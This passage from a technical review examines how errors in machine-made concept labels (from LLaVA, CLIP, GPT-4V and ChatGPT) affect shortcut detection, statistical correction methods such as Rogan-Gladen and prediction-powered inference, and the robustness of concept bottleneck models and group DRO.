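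Zhou and colleagues checked GPT-3.5's labels for "service" against human labels in CeBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 90.4%, close to the 92.9% average agreement among five human annotators. That is a good result for one concept, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether error rates differ between positive and negative reviews. If half of the reviews were positive and every mistake were a false yes in a positive review, the mistakes would add 19 percentage points to the difference in the rate of yes labels between the two classes. Such an extreme pattern is unlikely, and reporting the error rates separately for each class would have ruled it out.

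According to the labels, some concepts were much more common in positive reviews, including food in Yelp reviews and music in IMDB reviews. Zhou and colleagues used the same labels to measure how much a classifier relied on each concept. Their score is how much the concept raises accuracy on positive texts minus how much it raises accuracy on negative texts.

The score for music was 12.1 points after training on the original reviews and 8.3 after training without the negative reviews that mentioned music, even though removing those reviews should have strengthened the shortcut. Labelling errors could have contributed to the drop, since the labels determined both which reviews to remove and which test reviews to count. Ordinary variation between training runs could also explain it.

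### Mistakes at each step

A pipeline that starts from captions can lose a concept at several points. If an object is named in the captions of 70% of the pictures that contain it, the keyword extractor keeps it in 90% of those cases, and the merging step puts 95% of the extracted keywords in the right group, the overall true-positive rate is 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.60.

In one of SPELUNKA's published examples, the caption describes a small hut with a thatched roof, surrounded by pots and buckets. The extracted list includes "thatched" but not "roof", along with "side", "area" and "items", which give almost no information about the picture.

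Merging synonyms into one concept recovers some missed mentions but also accumulates false ones. If each of five synonyms wrongly appears in the captions of 2% of the images, independently of the others, the merged concept has a false-positive rate of nearly 10%.

A small error can then decide whether a word passes the threshold. In MetaShift, "benches", "catching" and "jumping" all had coefficients of 0.20, right at the threshold. Sampling variation alone typically moves these coefficients by about 0.03, so a similar set of photographs could easily have given a different list of words. Words near the threshold are also more likely to pass when chance raises their coefficients, so their published coefficients are probably a little too high on average.

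### Testing many concepts

A test at the 95% level flags about one in twenty concepts that have no real association. If a pipeline tests 500 such concepts, it will report about 25 of them.

This is a concern for SPELUNKA, which tests each entity at that level. Its 5-point minimum screens out many chance results for rare entities. But with 100 top-ranked images, sampling error alone often exceeds 5 points for entities in more than about 7% of the images, so the minimum adds little protection for those entities. Parent and colleagues also list entities that are significant for at least one of several models. With five models and independent errors, the chance of a false finding for an entity would rise from 5% to 23%.

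Most of the findings that could be checked on a second collection of faces are unlikely to be due to chance. If each finding's sign had an even chance of matching, 14 or more matches out of 15 would occur about once in 2,000 tries. But the check used the same captioner, so it doesn't rule out a consistent captioning error.

Two standard corrections deal with chance findings. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so 1,000 tests at an overall level of 0.05 require a p-value below 0.00005 for each. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

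pᵢ ≤ iq / m

and reports that result and all those before it. When the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false findings among the reported ones to at most q.

On MetaShift, the Bonferroni correction for 1,000 words would require a coefficient of only about 0.12, so the threshold of 0.2 that Kim, Wang and Qiu use is already stricter. Neither the correction nor the threshold helps with differential labelling error, which also produces small p-values.

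### Correcting the frequencies with human labels

The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of images from each class without seeing the model's answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) gives a reason for hiding those answers.

The form used in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed people the model's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases their answers towards it.

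The sample gives an estimate of a and b for each class. Solving the first equation in this section for π then gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and was designed for imperfect medical screening tests:

π̂ = (f − b) / (a − b)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to labels from language models. In the example with no true correlation, the correction removes the false difference between the classes, giving (0.36 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 10% for class A and (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 10% for class B.

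Estimating one pair of rates for both classes saves labour, but the correction then does not remove the part of the difference that came from unequal error rates. Here the pair would be a = 0.9 and b = 0.175, and the corrected shares would be 25.5% and −5.5%. The difference would grow from 22.5 points to 31, because the formula divides it by a − b.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same failure in real data. Language models judged answers to biology questions from two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer but gave an interval from −64 to +53 points.

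### Prediction-powered inference

Small values of a − b make the Rogan-Gladen estimator unstable, because it divides every sampling error by that number. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that avoids the division. It subtracts the model's average error on the human-checked images from the share it marks among the rest:

π̂ = f − average of (machine label − human label)

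For m checked and n unchecked images, the 95% interval is

π̂ ± 1.96 √(s²_error / m + s²_label / n)

where s²_error is the variance of the machine label minus the human label, and s²_label is the variance of the machine labels.

If the machine labels are poor, this interval can be wider than one from the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem with a weight λ:

π̂ = human average + λ(f on unchecked images − f on checked images)

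The estimate uses only the human labels when λ = 0 and matches the one from ordinary prediction-powered inference when λ = 1. The method sets λ from the data to make the interval as narrow as possible.

Suppose each class in the example has 2,000 images and people check 200 from each. In class A, they find the concept in 20 images. The model marked 18 of those 20 and 54 of the other 180. In class B, they also find the concept in 20 images, and the model marked 18 of those and 9 of the other 180. For class A, the model's average error is 72/200 − 20/200 = 0.26, so the estimated share of images with the concept is 0.36 − 0.26 = 10%. For class B, the average error is 27/200 − 20/200 = 0.035, so the estimate is 0.135 − 0.035 = 10%.

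The table compares the methods. Most of the margins follow from variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Class A | Class B | Difference in points, with approximate 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labels, uncorrected | 36.0% | 13.5% | 22.5 ± 3 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared rates | 25.5% | −5.5% | 31 ± 6 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate rates | 10% | 10% | 0 ± 12 |
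| Prediction-powered inference | 10% | 10% | 0 ± 8 |
| Human labels alone | 10% | 10% | 0 ± 6 |
| PPI++ | 10% | 10% | 0 ± 5 |

The two wrong methods have some of the narrowest margins of error. Among the others, PPI++ does best, but only slightly better than ignoring the 3,600 unchecked images. The labels in class A are too poor to add much, and the best λ is about 0.2 there, compared with 0.6 in class B.

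Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator, and that no method of this kind is more precise than PPI++ with the best λ. With many unchecked images, PPI++ needs about 1 − r² times as many human labels as an ordinary survey, where r is the correlation between the machine and human labels. By that rule, the machine labels would reduce the number of human labels needed by about 14% in class A and 56% in class B. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning how many human labels to collect.

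The Rogan-Gladen estimator still has an advantage when the balance of the checked sample differs from that of the data. A team might create this difference deliberately by adding examples of a rare concept, because a random sample would contain few. In a test of such a mismatch in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), the estimator's bias stayed below 0.7 points on average, while a method that calibrates continuous scores was off by up to 14 points. Prediction-powered inference would also need reweighting in this case, because its correction is an average over the checked sample.

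### What the sample has to contain

The accuracy of a correction depends on the sample used to estimate the labeller's error rates. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity (1 − b) for one film catalogue was estimated from three human labels, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a better basis for its correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar, and in a calibration sample of 164 pairs it recognized 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The paper calculated its intervals by resampling both the reviewed papers and the error rates 10,000 times, so they include the uncertainty in a and b. It also states its main assumption, that the error rates are constant across all 65,704 pairs. A search for shortcuts has to test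 that assumption because it compares classes whose images differ.

Fiedler recommends reporting a − b for each group, along with the difference between the groups and its confidence interval. In the worked example, the values of a − b are 0.60 and 0.85. But equal values of a − b don't guarantee a fair comparison. A model with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3 in one class and a = 0.65 and b = 0.05 in the other has a − b = 0.6 in both. If 10% of each class had the concept, the model would mark it in 36% of the first class and 11% of the second. Comparing a and b separately is safer.

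Even PPI++ did not fully correct Fiedler's biology comparison. With Mistral Large as the judge, it got the direction right but estimated Gemma's lead at about 15 points, when the true lead was 4.8. Its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true value.

To save labour, most teams will want to check only the concepts that a pipeline flags. This can expose correlations created by the labelling model, but it misses shortcuts whose coefficients fell below the threshold. Finding those requires human labels for some of the unflagged concepts.

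## Does training on machine-made concept labels make classifiers more robust?

Kim and colleagues got higher worst-group accuracy on all three of their benchmarks from a CBM trained with LLaVA's labels than from an ordinary network. They used the independent version of the CBM, in which a ResNet-50 pretrained for ImageNet classification predicts the concepts and a small four-layer network predicts the class. They trained both parts using LLaVA's yes-or-no answers in place of true concept labels, and did not use LLaVA after training.

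The table gives worst-group accuracy. Label-free CBM is an earlier design that, like Post-hoc CBM, takes its concept scores from CLIP.

| Method | MetaShift | ImageNet-Opener | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.1% | 68.0% | 72.6% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 71.4% | 45.0% | 31.6% |
| Label-free CBM | 64.1% | 82.5% | 55.0% |
| CBM with LLaVA's labels | 78.0% | 90.0% | 83.2% |
| CBM with human labels | | | 85.0% |
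| Group DRO | 66.0% | 76.0% | 91.4% |

Kim and colleagues call group DRO an oracle because it requires a group label for every training image. The description is fair for Waterbirds but not for MetaShift. Group DRO gives more weight to groups that break the correlation, and MetaShift's training set has no such groups, since it contains no cats on benches or dogs on sofas.

The worst group is also fixed in advance on MetaShift (dogs) and ImageNet-Opener (can openers without a can). A classifier that tends to answer "can opener" will do well on the ImageNet-Opener group whatever it has learned. This may explain how the Label-free CBM reached 82.5% accuracy on that group with "a can" still on its concept list. Its average accuracy was 78.0%, so it must have done worse on other images.

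MetaShift doesn't seem to have this problem. If the test set has as many cats as dogs, the average accuracies imply that the ordinary network recognized about 84% of the cats and the LLaVA-based CBM about 82%. The CBM therefore gained 16 points on dogs and lost only about 2 on cats.

### Where the gain comes from

The pipeline's search for shortcuts contributed little to the MetaShift result. Without removing any concepts, Kim and colleagues got 75.2% accuracy on the worst group, achieving about four fifths of the full pipeline's gain over ordinary training. Removing the three concepts added 2.8 points for dogs, but average accuracy fell from 80.6% to 80.0%. If there were equal numbers of cats and dogs, accuracy on cats would have fallen by about 4 points.

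On ImageNet-Opener, correcting LLaVA's labels mattered more. With the original labels, the CBM's worst-group accuracy was 80.0%, slightly lower than the Label-free CBM's. After Kim and colleagues had LLaVA relabel the images for "wood material" and "knife-like shape" with the background removed, worst-group accuracy rose to 90.0% and average accuracy rose from 82.4% to 86.1%.

This is a large effect for two concepts out of 42, but it may come from very few images. Kim and colleagues measured four worst-group figures on this dataset themselves, and all are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a group of 40 test images. If the group was that size, the CBM got 36 right instead of 32, which could be luck. The 68.0% for ordinary training comes from an earlier paper, and 68.0% of 40 isn't a whole number, so that test may have used different images or averaged several runs.

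For Waterbirds, Kim and colleagues compared CBMs that used the same concept list, either the 112 CUB attributes or 370 attributes that GPT-3 had proposed for CUB. Both lists describe only the bird.

| Concept list | Source of the concept scores or labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 attributes | CLIP (Post-hoc CBM) | 31.6% | 91.7% |
| 112 attributes | LLaVA | 80.8% | 83.8% |
| 112 attributes | People | 85.0% | 98.4% |
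| 370 attributes | CLIP (Label-free CBM) | 55.0% | 82.8% |
| 370 attributes | LLaVA | 80.5% | 94.1% |

Both CBMs use the same 112 attributes, so the concept list can't explain the gap between 31.6% and 80.8%. But the source of the labels isn't the only difference, because the Post-hoc CBM uses continuous scores from an unchanged CLIP, while the other trains its own network on yes-or-no labels. The same was true in the test that predicted the background from concept scores. The gap also overstates the benefit of machine labels, because the Post-hoc CBM did far worse than a network with no concepts. Compared with ordinary training, LLaVA's labels added 8.2 points.

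Training on machine-made labels made classifiers much less accurate on typical images. Average accuracy is weighted like the training set, so it mostly reflects landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. The CBM with LLaVA's labels was 14.6 points behind the one with human labels on average accuracy, and 4.2 points behind on the worst group. A small gap between average and worst-group accuracy can simply mean that a classifier makes mistakes on every group.

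LLaVA's labels helped even though about four in five of its yes answers about these attributes were wrong. When prompted directly, LLaVA classified only 4% of the landbirds on water correctly, while the CBM with the longer list of 428 concepts classified at least 83.2% of every group correctly. One reason the CBM did well despite LLaVA's errors is that its second part, a small network, learns from correct class labels. If LLaVA wrongly labels most gulls as having a hooked beak, the network can still learn that this label suggests a waterbird.

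Another likely reason is that many of the concepts vary within a class. A network that only has to separate waterbirds from landbirds can rely on the water, but water is little help in telling a duck's beak from a gull's. Learning many such concepts forces the network to use the bird's features, but doesn't force it to ignore the background. Webbed feet usually appear near water in the training set, so even with perfect labels, a network could learn to use water to predict them. This may be why the CBM with human labels reached only 85.0% on the worst group.

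If this explanation is right, the names of the concepts may matter less than having many different things to predict. One could test this by replacing LLaVA's labels with the same number of consistent but meaningless yes-or-no labels, such as the signs of random projections of an image vector. Kim and colleagues didn't run such a test.

### The work people still did

Kim and colleagues replaced the human concept labels, but people still had to do several things:

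- Label the class of every training image.
- Write prompts and worked examples for each dataset.
- Choose the thresholds for flagging words.
- Inspect LLaVA's answers for mistakes and decide how to repair them.
- Choose when to stop training, using worst-group accuracy on a validation set.

The last item matters most, because it requires background labels for the Waterbirds validation images. On ImageNet-Opener, someone has to mark which can openers appear with a can. On MetaShift the class labels are enough, because the worst group consists of all the dogs. The pipeline is meant to find the shortcut, but a team can't make this choice without already knowing what the shortcut is.

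Stopping training at the best worst-group accuracy probably has a large effect. The ordinary network in this comparison, which was also stopped at that point, reached 72.6% on Waterbirds, while those that Sagawa and colleagues trained reached 60.0%, or 63.7% with careful tuning. The gap may have other causes, since the experiments differ, but it is about as large as the 10.6 points that the CBM added. Kim and colleagues give no results for stopping at the best average accuracy, which most users would have to do.

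### Machine labels as groups

A foundation model could supply the missing group labels. In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) have a person describe the shortcut in words, and a foundation model then labels every training example for that one feature. The class labels and these machine labels together define the groups for group DRO.

The method uses the model to identify the background, which is much easier than identifying the bird. CLIP correctly identified the background in at least 90.6% of images in every Waterbirds group, but the type of bird in only 59.4% of images in the worst group. Larger CLIP models were better at identifying backgrounds but depended on them just as much when classifying the birds. Telling the model to ignore the background raised worst-group accuracy on bird type only from 59.4% to 61.4%.

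Setlur and colleagues explain this difference with a simple mathematical model. The class y is 1 or −1, and the shortcut c equals y with a probability p of more than one half. Each image contains a noisy signal of the class, x₁ = y + noise, and a clear signal of the shortcut, x₂ = c. A CLIP-like model learns from these images and from captions that mention either the class or the shortcut. It gives "waterbird" and "water" nearly the same vector because the two phrases go with nearly the same images. The image vector depends mainly on x₂ because x₂ is less noisy than x₁, so the word "waterbird" works as a detector of water. In this setup, the model's class predictions for the worst group are worse than guessing, while its predictions of the shortcut are almost perfect.

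CLIP's weakness as a labeller of bird parts is therefore an advantage here. The table compares the worst-group accuracy of classifiers trained in three ways. The image classifiers are simple models that take CLIP's vectors as input or, for the X-rays, vectors from a medical version of CLIP.

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Machine-made groups | Human-made groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
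| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 70.7% | 91.1% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | Gender | Hair colour | 54.8% | 88.1% | 90.8% |
| CivilComments | Toxicity | Group mentioned | 61.4% | 77.8% | 80.2% |
| MNLI | Relation between sentences | Negation words | 67.3% | 81.3% | 81.5% |
| Chest X-rays | Pneumothorax | Chest drain | 51.8% | 68.6% | |

Where human-made groups were available, the machine-made ones did nearly as well, within 3 points. Training on the machine-made groups also lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.8% to 94.3%. These results can't be compared directly with the CBM's 83.2% because Kim and colleagues used a different network. But their gain over ordinary training was about twice as large as the CBM's, and labelling one feature takes far less work than labelling 428.

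Labelling errors put a limit on this method. Setlur and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the worst-group error is at most roughly

√(log(CK/δ) / n) + the error rate of the shortcut labels

where C measures how flexible the classifier is, K is the number of groups, n is the number of training examples and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The first term is the error that would remain with perfect group labels.

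Concept labels with a low overall error rate can still be wrong for much of a small group. The Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 on water. If a model mislabels 5% of the backgrounds, about 53 waterbirds on water will join the "land" group and make up about half of it. Group DRO can still work in this case, probably because the classifier gets those birds right anyway and most of the group's error comes from the birds that really are on land.

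### Chest drains in X-rays

The last row of the table is the closest to a real application. Pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube called a chest drain. A classifier can therefore score well by detecting the drain, but it will then miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. No public labels showed which X-rays contained a drain, so Setlur and colleagues had GPT-4V mark drains in 2,400 images from the Chest X-ray14 dataset. Using those marks to define groups raised worst-group accuracy from 51.8% to 68.6%. The best of the other methods they tried reached 60.2%.

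GPT-4V's labels also define the groups in the test, so its mistakes affect the score. Suppose the worst group is pneumothorax patients without a drain, and 30% of the X-rays that GPT-4V put in this group do show one. If the classifier gets 90% of those X-rays right, a score of 68.6% for the group means that it gets only about 59% of the X-rays without a drain right.

Some of the gain may also be unrelated to drains. Even with random marks, group DRO would put more weight on whichever diagnosis was harder to classify, which alone could raise the worst group's score. Retraining with the marks shuffled among X-rays with the same diagnosis would show how much of the 16.8-point gain depends on GPT-4V recognizing drains.

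The method also needs someone to name the shortcut, and Setlur and colleagues leave finding it to future work. Words flagged in captions could be candidates.

### What random errors do to a CBM

To measure the effect of wrong concept labels, Park and colleagues flipped each of CUB's cleaned labels with a fixed probability, then trained a CBM to recognize the 200 species. The last column gives the results when someone corrects every concept for the test images before the CBM predicts the species.

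| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy with all concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the CBM's accuracy by 16.6 points. At 40%, the CBM was nearly useless, although it still got 85.4% of the concepts right. Answering "no" for every concept would already get about 80% right, because a typical bird has only about a fifth of them.

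Some concepts lost much more accuracy than others. Park and colleagues found that about 23% of the concepts for one species, Le Conte's sparrow, lost more accuracy than average. Across the dataset, with 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% on such "susceptible" concepts and 98.6% on the rest. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all susceptible.

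The paper suggests that the susceptible concepts are more ambiguous. A simpler explanation is that they are mostly attributes the species has. If a concept is present in 10% of the images, flipping 40% of its labels makes 42% of them "yes". When the network can't distinguish the real "yes" labels from the flipped ones, the best guess is "no". That guess is correct for the roughly 80% of attributes that a bird lacks, but it misses the ones that identify the bird.

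These results seem to contradict those of Schmalwasser and colleagues, who flipped a quarter of the labels in a dataset of computer-generated shapes and found almost no harm. The number of images per class probably explains much of the difference, because random errors cancel out when a network is trained on many examples of the same thing. CUB has only about 30 training photographs per species, while AwA2, a dataset of 50 kinds of animal, has about 750 photographs of each. Flipping 30% of the labels caused a drop of 9.4 points on AwA2, compared with 51 on CUB.

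CUB's cleaned labels are the same for every bird of a species, so another majority vote would remove most of this noise. With 30 photographs of a species, the vote would get more than 99.9% of the labels right if 20% were flipped, and about 82% right if 40% were flipped. But a vote can't fix a mistake that a model makes in most photographs of a species.

Training both parts of the CBM together made species accuracy much less sensitive to label errors. With 40% of the labels flipped, the jointly trained model still identified the species of 50.1% of the birds. But its concept accuracy was 57.3%, far below the score from answering "no" for every concept. The concept scores must therefore carry information about the species that has little to do with the concepts they are named after, and information about the background could reach the species prediction in the same way.

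### Why a model's errors are different

A labelling model's mistakes are systematic. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT which of the 112 attributes each species has and applied its answers to every photograph of that species. The similarity between these labels and the human ones was only 21.8%. Random yes-or-no labels would usually match more often than that, so the figure probably measures how much the yes labels overlap. Yet a CBM trained on ChatGPT's labels recognized 68.5% of the birds, only 5.8 percentage points fewer than with human labels.

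Systematic labeling errors can leave a classifier accurate while making its explanations false, because a CBM can recognize a species by a distinctive, easily predicted pattern of labels even if the labels are wrong. If ChatGPT gives every crow the same ten wrong labels, the pattern still identifies crows. But if random flips change about eleven of the 112 labels for each photograph, no two crows have the same pattern.

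The order can be reversed for robustness. Suppose every waterbird has webbed feet and no landbird does, and someone classifies the Waterbirds training images by the label "webbed feet" alone. One labeller gets a random 20% of the answers wrong, while the other answers "yes" whenever the picture contains water.

| | Random flips | "Yes" whenever there is water |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on the training set | 80% | 95% |
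| Landbirds on land, waterbirds on water | 80% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water, waterbirds on land | 80% | 0% |

The second labeller looks better on average, but its concept labels depend on the shortcut. More training images wouldn't help, because the same mistake appears in all of them.

Park and colleagues also tried less random errors, such as flipping labels within a set of related attributes like wing colours, and found similar losses in accuracy. None of these errors depended on the background, and the study measured accuracy on ordinary CUB photographs. Its figures therefore indicate how much careless labelling reduces accuracy, but not how strongly a CBM trained on LLaVA's or CLIP's labels will rely on a shortcut.

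### Sharpness-aware training

One repair changes how the network learns and needs no new labels. Sharpness-aware minimization looks for weights w whose error stays low even after a small change ε:

minimize over w: the largest value of error(w + ε) for any ε no longer than ρ

At each step, the program moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the error fastest, calculates the correction that would reduce the error at that point, and applies it to the original weights. A network that has fitted individual wrong labels tends to be sensitive to such changes in its weights, so the method favours solutions that depend less on those labels.

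Park and colleagues found that the method raised species accuracy on CUB by 4.7 points with no labels flipped, from 57.7% to 61.8% with 10% flipped, and from 50.3% to 54.2% with 20% flipped. With 40% flipped, accuracy reached only 5.0% even with the method. So most of the benefit probably comes from better training in general, and the method makes up for only a small part of the damage from wrong labels.

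### Correcting the most uncertain concepts

The second repair uses a person when the classifier is running. For each new image, the CBM ranks its concept predictions by entropy, which for a predicted probability p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is highest, at 1, when p is 0.5. A person then corrects the concepts at the top of the list. Park and colleagues simulated these corrections with CUB's labels. The table shows species accuracy.

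| Labels flipped in training | No corrections | 5 random concepts | 5 most uncertain | 10 most uncertain | 10 most uncertain, with sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74.3% | 75.6% | 81.8% | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 56.2% | 71.2% | 82.0% | 85.1% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 6.9% | 10.7% | 12.4% |

When 20% of the labels are flipped, five well-chosen corrections recover most of the lost accuracy. But someone has to make them correctly for every new photograph. Park and colleagues found that concept bottleneck models trained on flipped labels were also more easily misled by wrong corrections.

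Ranking by entropy works because random label flips make the network's predictions uncertain. A systematic error can make them confident instead. If LLaVA nearly always reports webbed feet when the background is water, the CBM may predict them there with a probability of 0.95. The entropy is then only 0.29, and the mistake could easily rank too low for anyone to check.

### Spreading a few human labels

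In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) correct the concepts before the classifier learns from them. They have people label a small set of images, then use a foundation model to extend those labels to the rest. They use the foundation model, either CLIP or DINOv3, only to compute an image vector z, not to answer questions about concepts.

A Gaussian process for each concept does the extending. This is a statistical method that estimates an unknown value from known values nearby and also gives the uncertainty of the estimate. Here the similarity of two images a and b depends on the distance between their vectors:

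K(a, b) = α² exp(−‖z_a − z_b‖² / 2ρ²)

The constants α and ρ come from the data. (This ρ is unrelated to the one in sharpness-aware training.) The estimate for "hooked beak" will be high if an unlabelled bird is close to several birds with a hooked beak, and uncertain if no labelled bird is nearby. A linear classifier then learns to predict the class from the estimates for all the training images.

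People first label all the concepts in 40 random images. In each of five further rounds, the program draws 95 more images, and people label the concepts for which its predictions are least certain, up to the number of labels needed for 60 full images. The total is equivalent to labeling 340 images in full. The table shows the average F1 for the concepts, using CLIP's vectors. Derma is a collection of skin lesion photographs.

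| Dataset | Share of training images labelled | Best CBM with machine labels only | Hybrid | CBM with human labels for every image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.7% | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Derma | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The gain is especially large on Shapes3D, where foundation models had done badly when the same research group asked them for labels directly. CLIP's vectors evidently contain the colours and shapes, and a few hundred human labels are enough to find them. Debole and colleagues report that on CUB, labels for just the first 40 images, under 1% of the training set, raised the concept F1 by about 32% over CLIP's own scores.

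The hybrid's predicted probabilities were also closer to actual frequencies, with a calibration error of 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.14 to 0.89 for CBMs with only machine labels. Class predictions improved most on CUB, where F1 rose from 0.67 for the best machine-labelled CBM to 0.80 for the hybrid with CLIP and 0.88 with DINOv3.

The Gaussian process may not be essential, because a simple linear classifier on DINOv3's vectors did about as well on CelebA and Derma with the same number of labels. Choosing uncertain concepts also made little difference by the end. It gave a concept F1 of 0.82 on CUB, compared with 0.81 for randomly chosen images. Most of the benefit seems to come from combining good image vectors with some correct labels.

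On CUB, labelling 340 images with 112 concepts each takes about 38,000 human labels. Correcting ten concepts in each of 3,800 new photographs takes about the same number, so labelling in advance takes fewer human labels for any classifier that will see more photographs than that. It also lets the classifier run without a person present to make corrections.

Debole and colleagues don't report worst-group accuracy, and there is reason to doubt that the hybrid would do well on it. A random sample of 340 Waterbirds training images would contain about four waterbirds on land and 13 landbirds on water, so nearly all the webbed feet in it would be near water. CLIP's vectors describe the whole picture, so the Gaussian process could easily learn to predict webbed feet from the background, even if every human label were correct. People would need to label many more waterbirds on land and landbirds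 on water. CLIP could help find them, since it recognizes backgrounds much better than birds.
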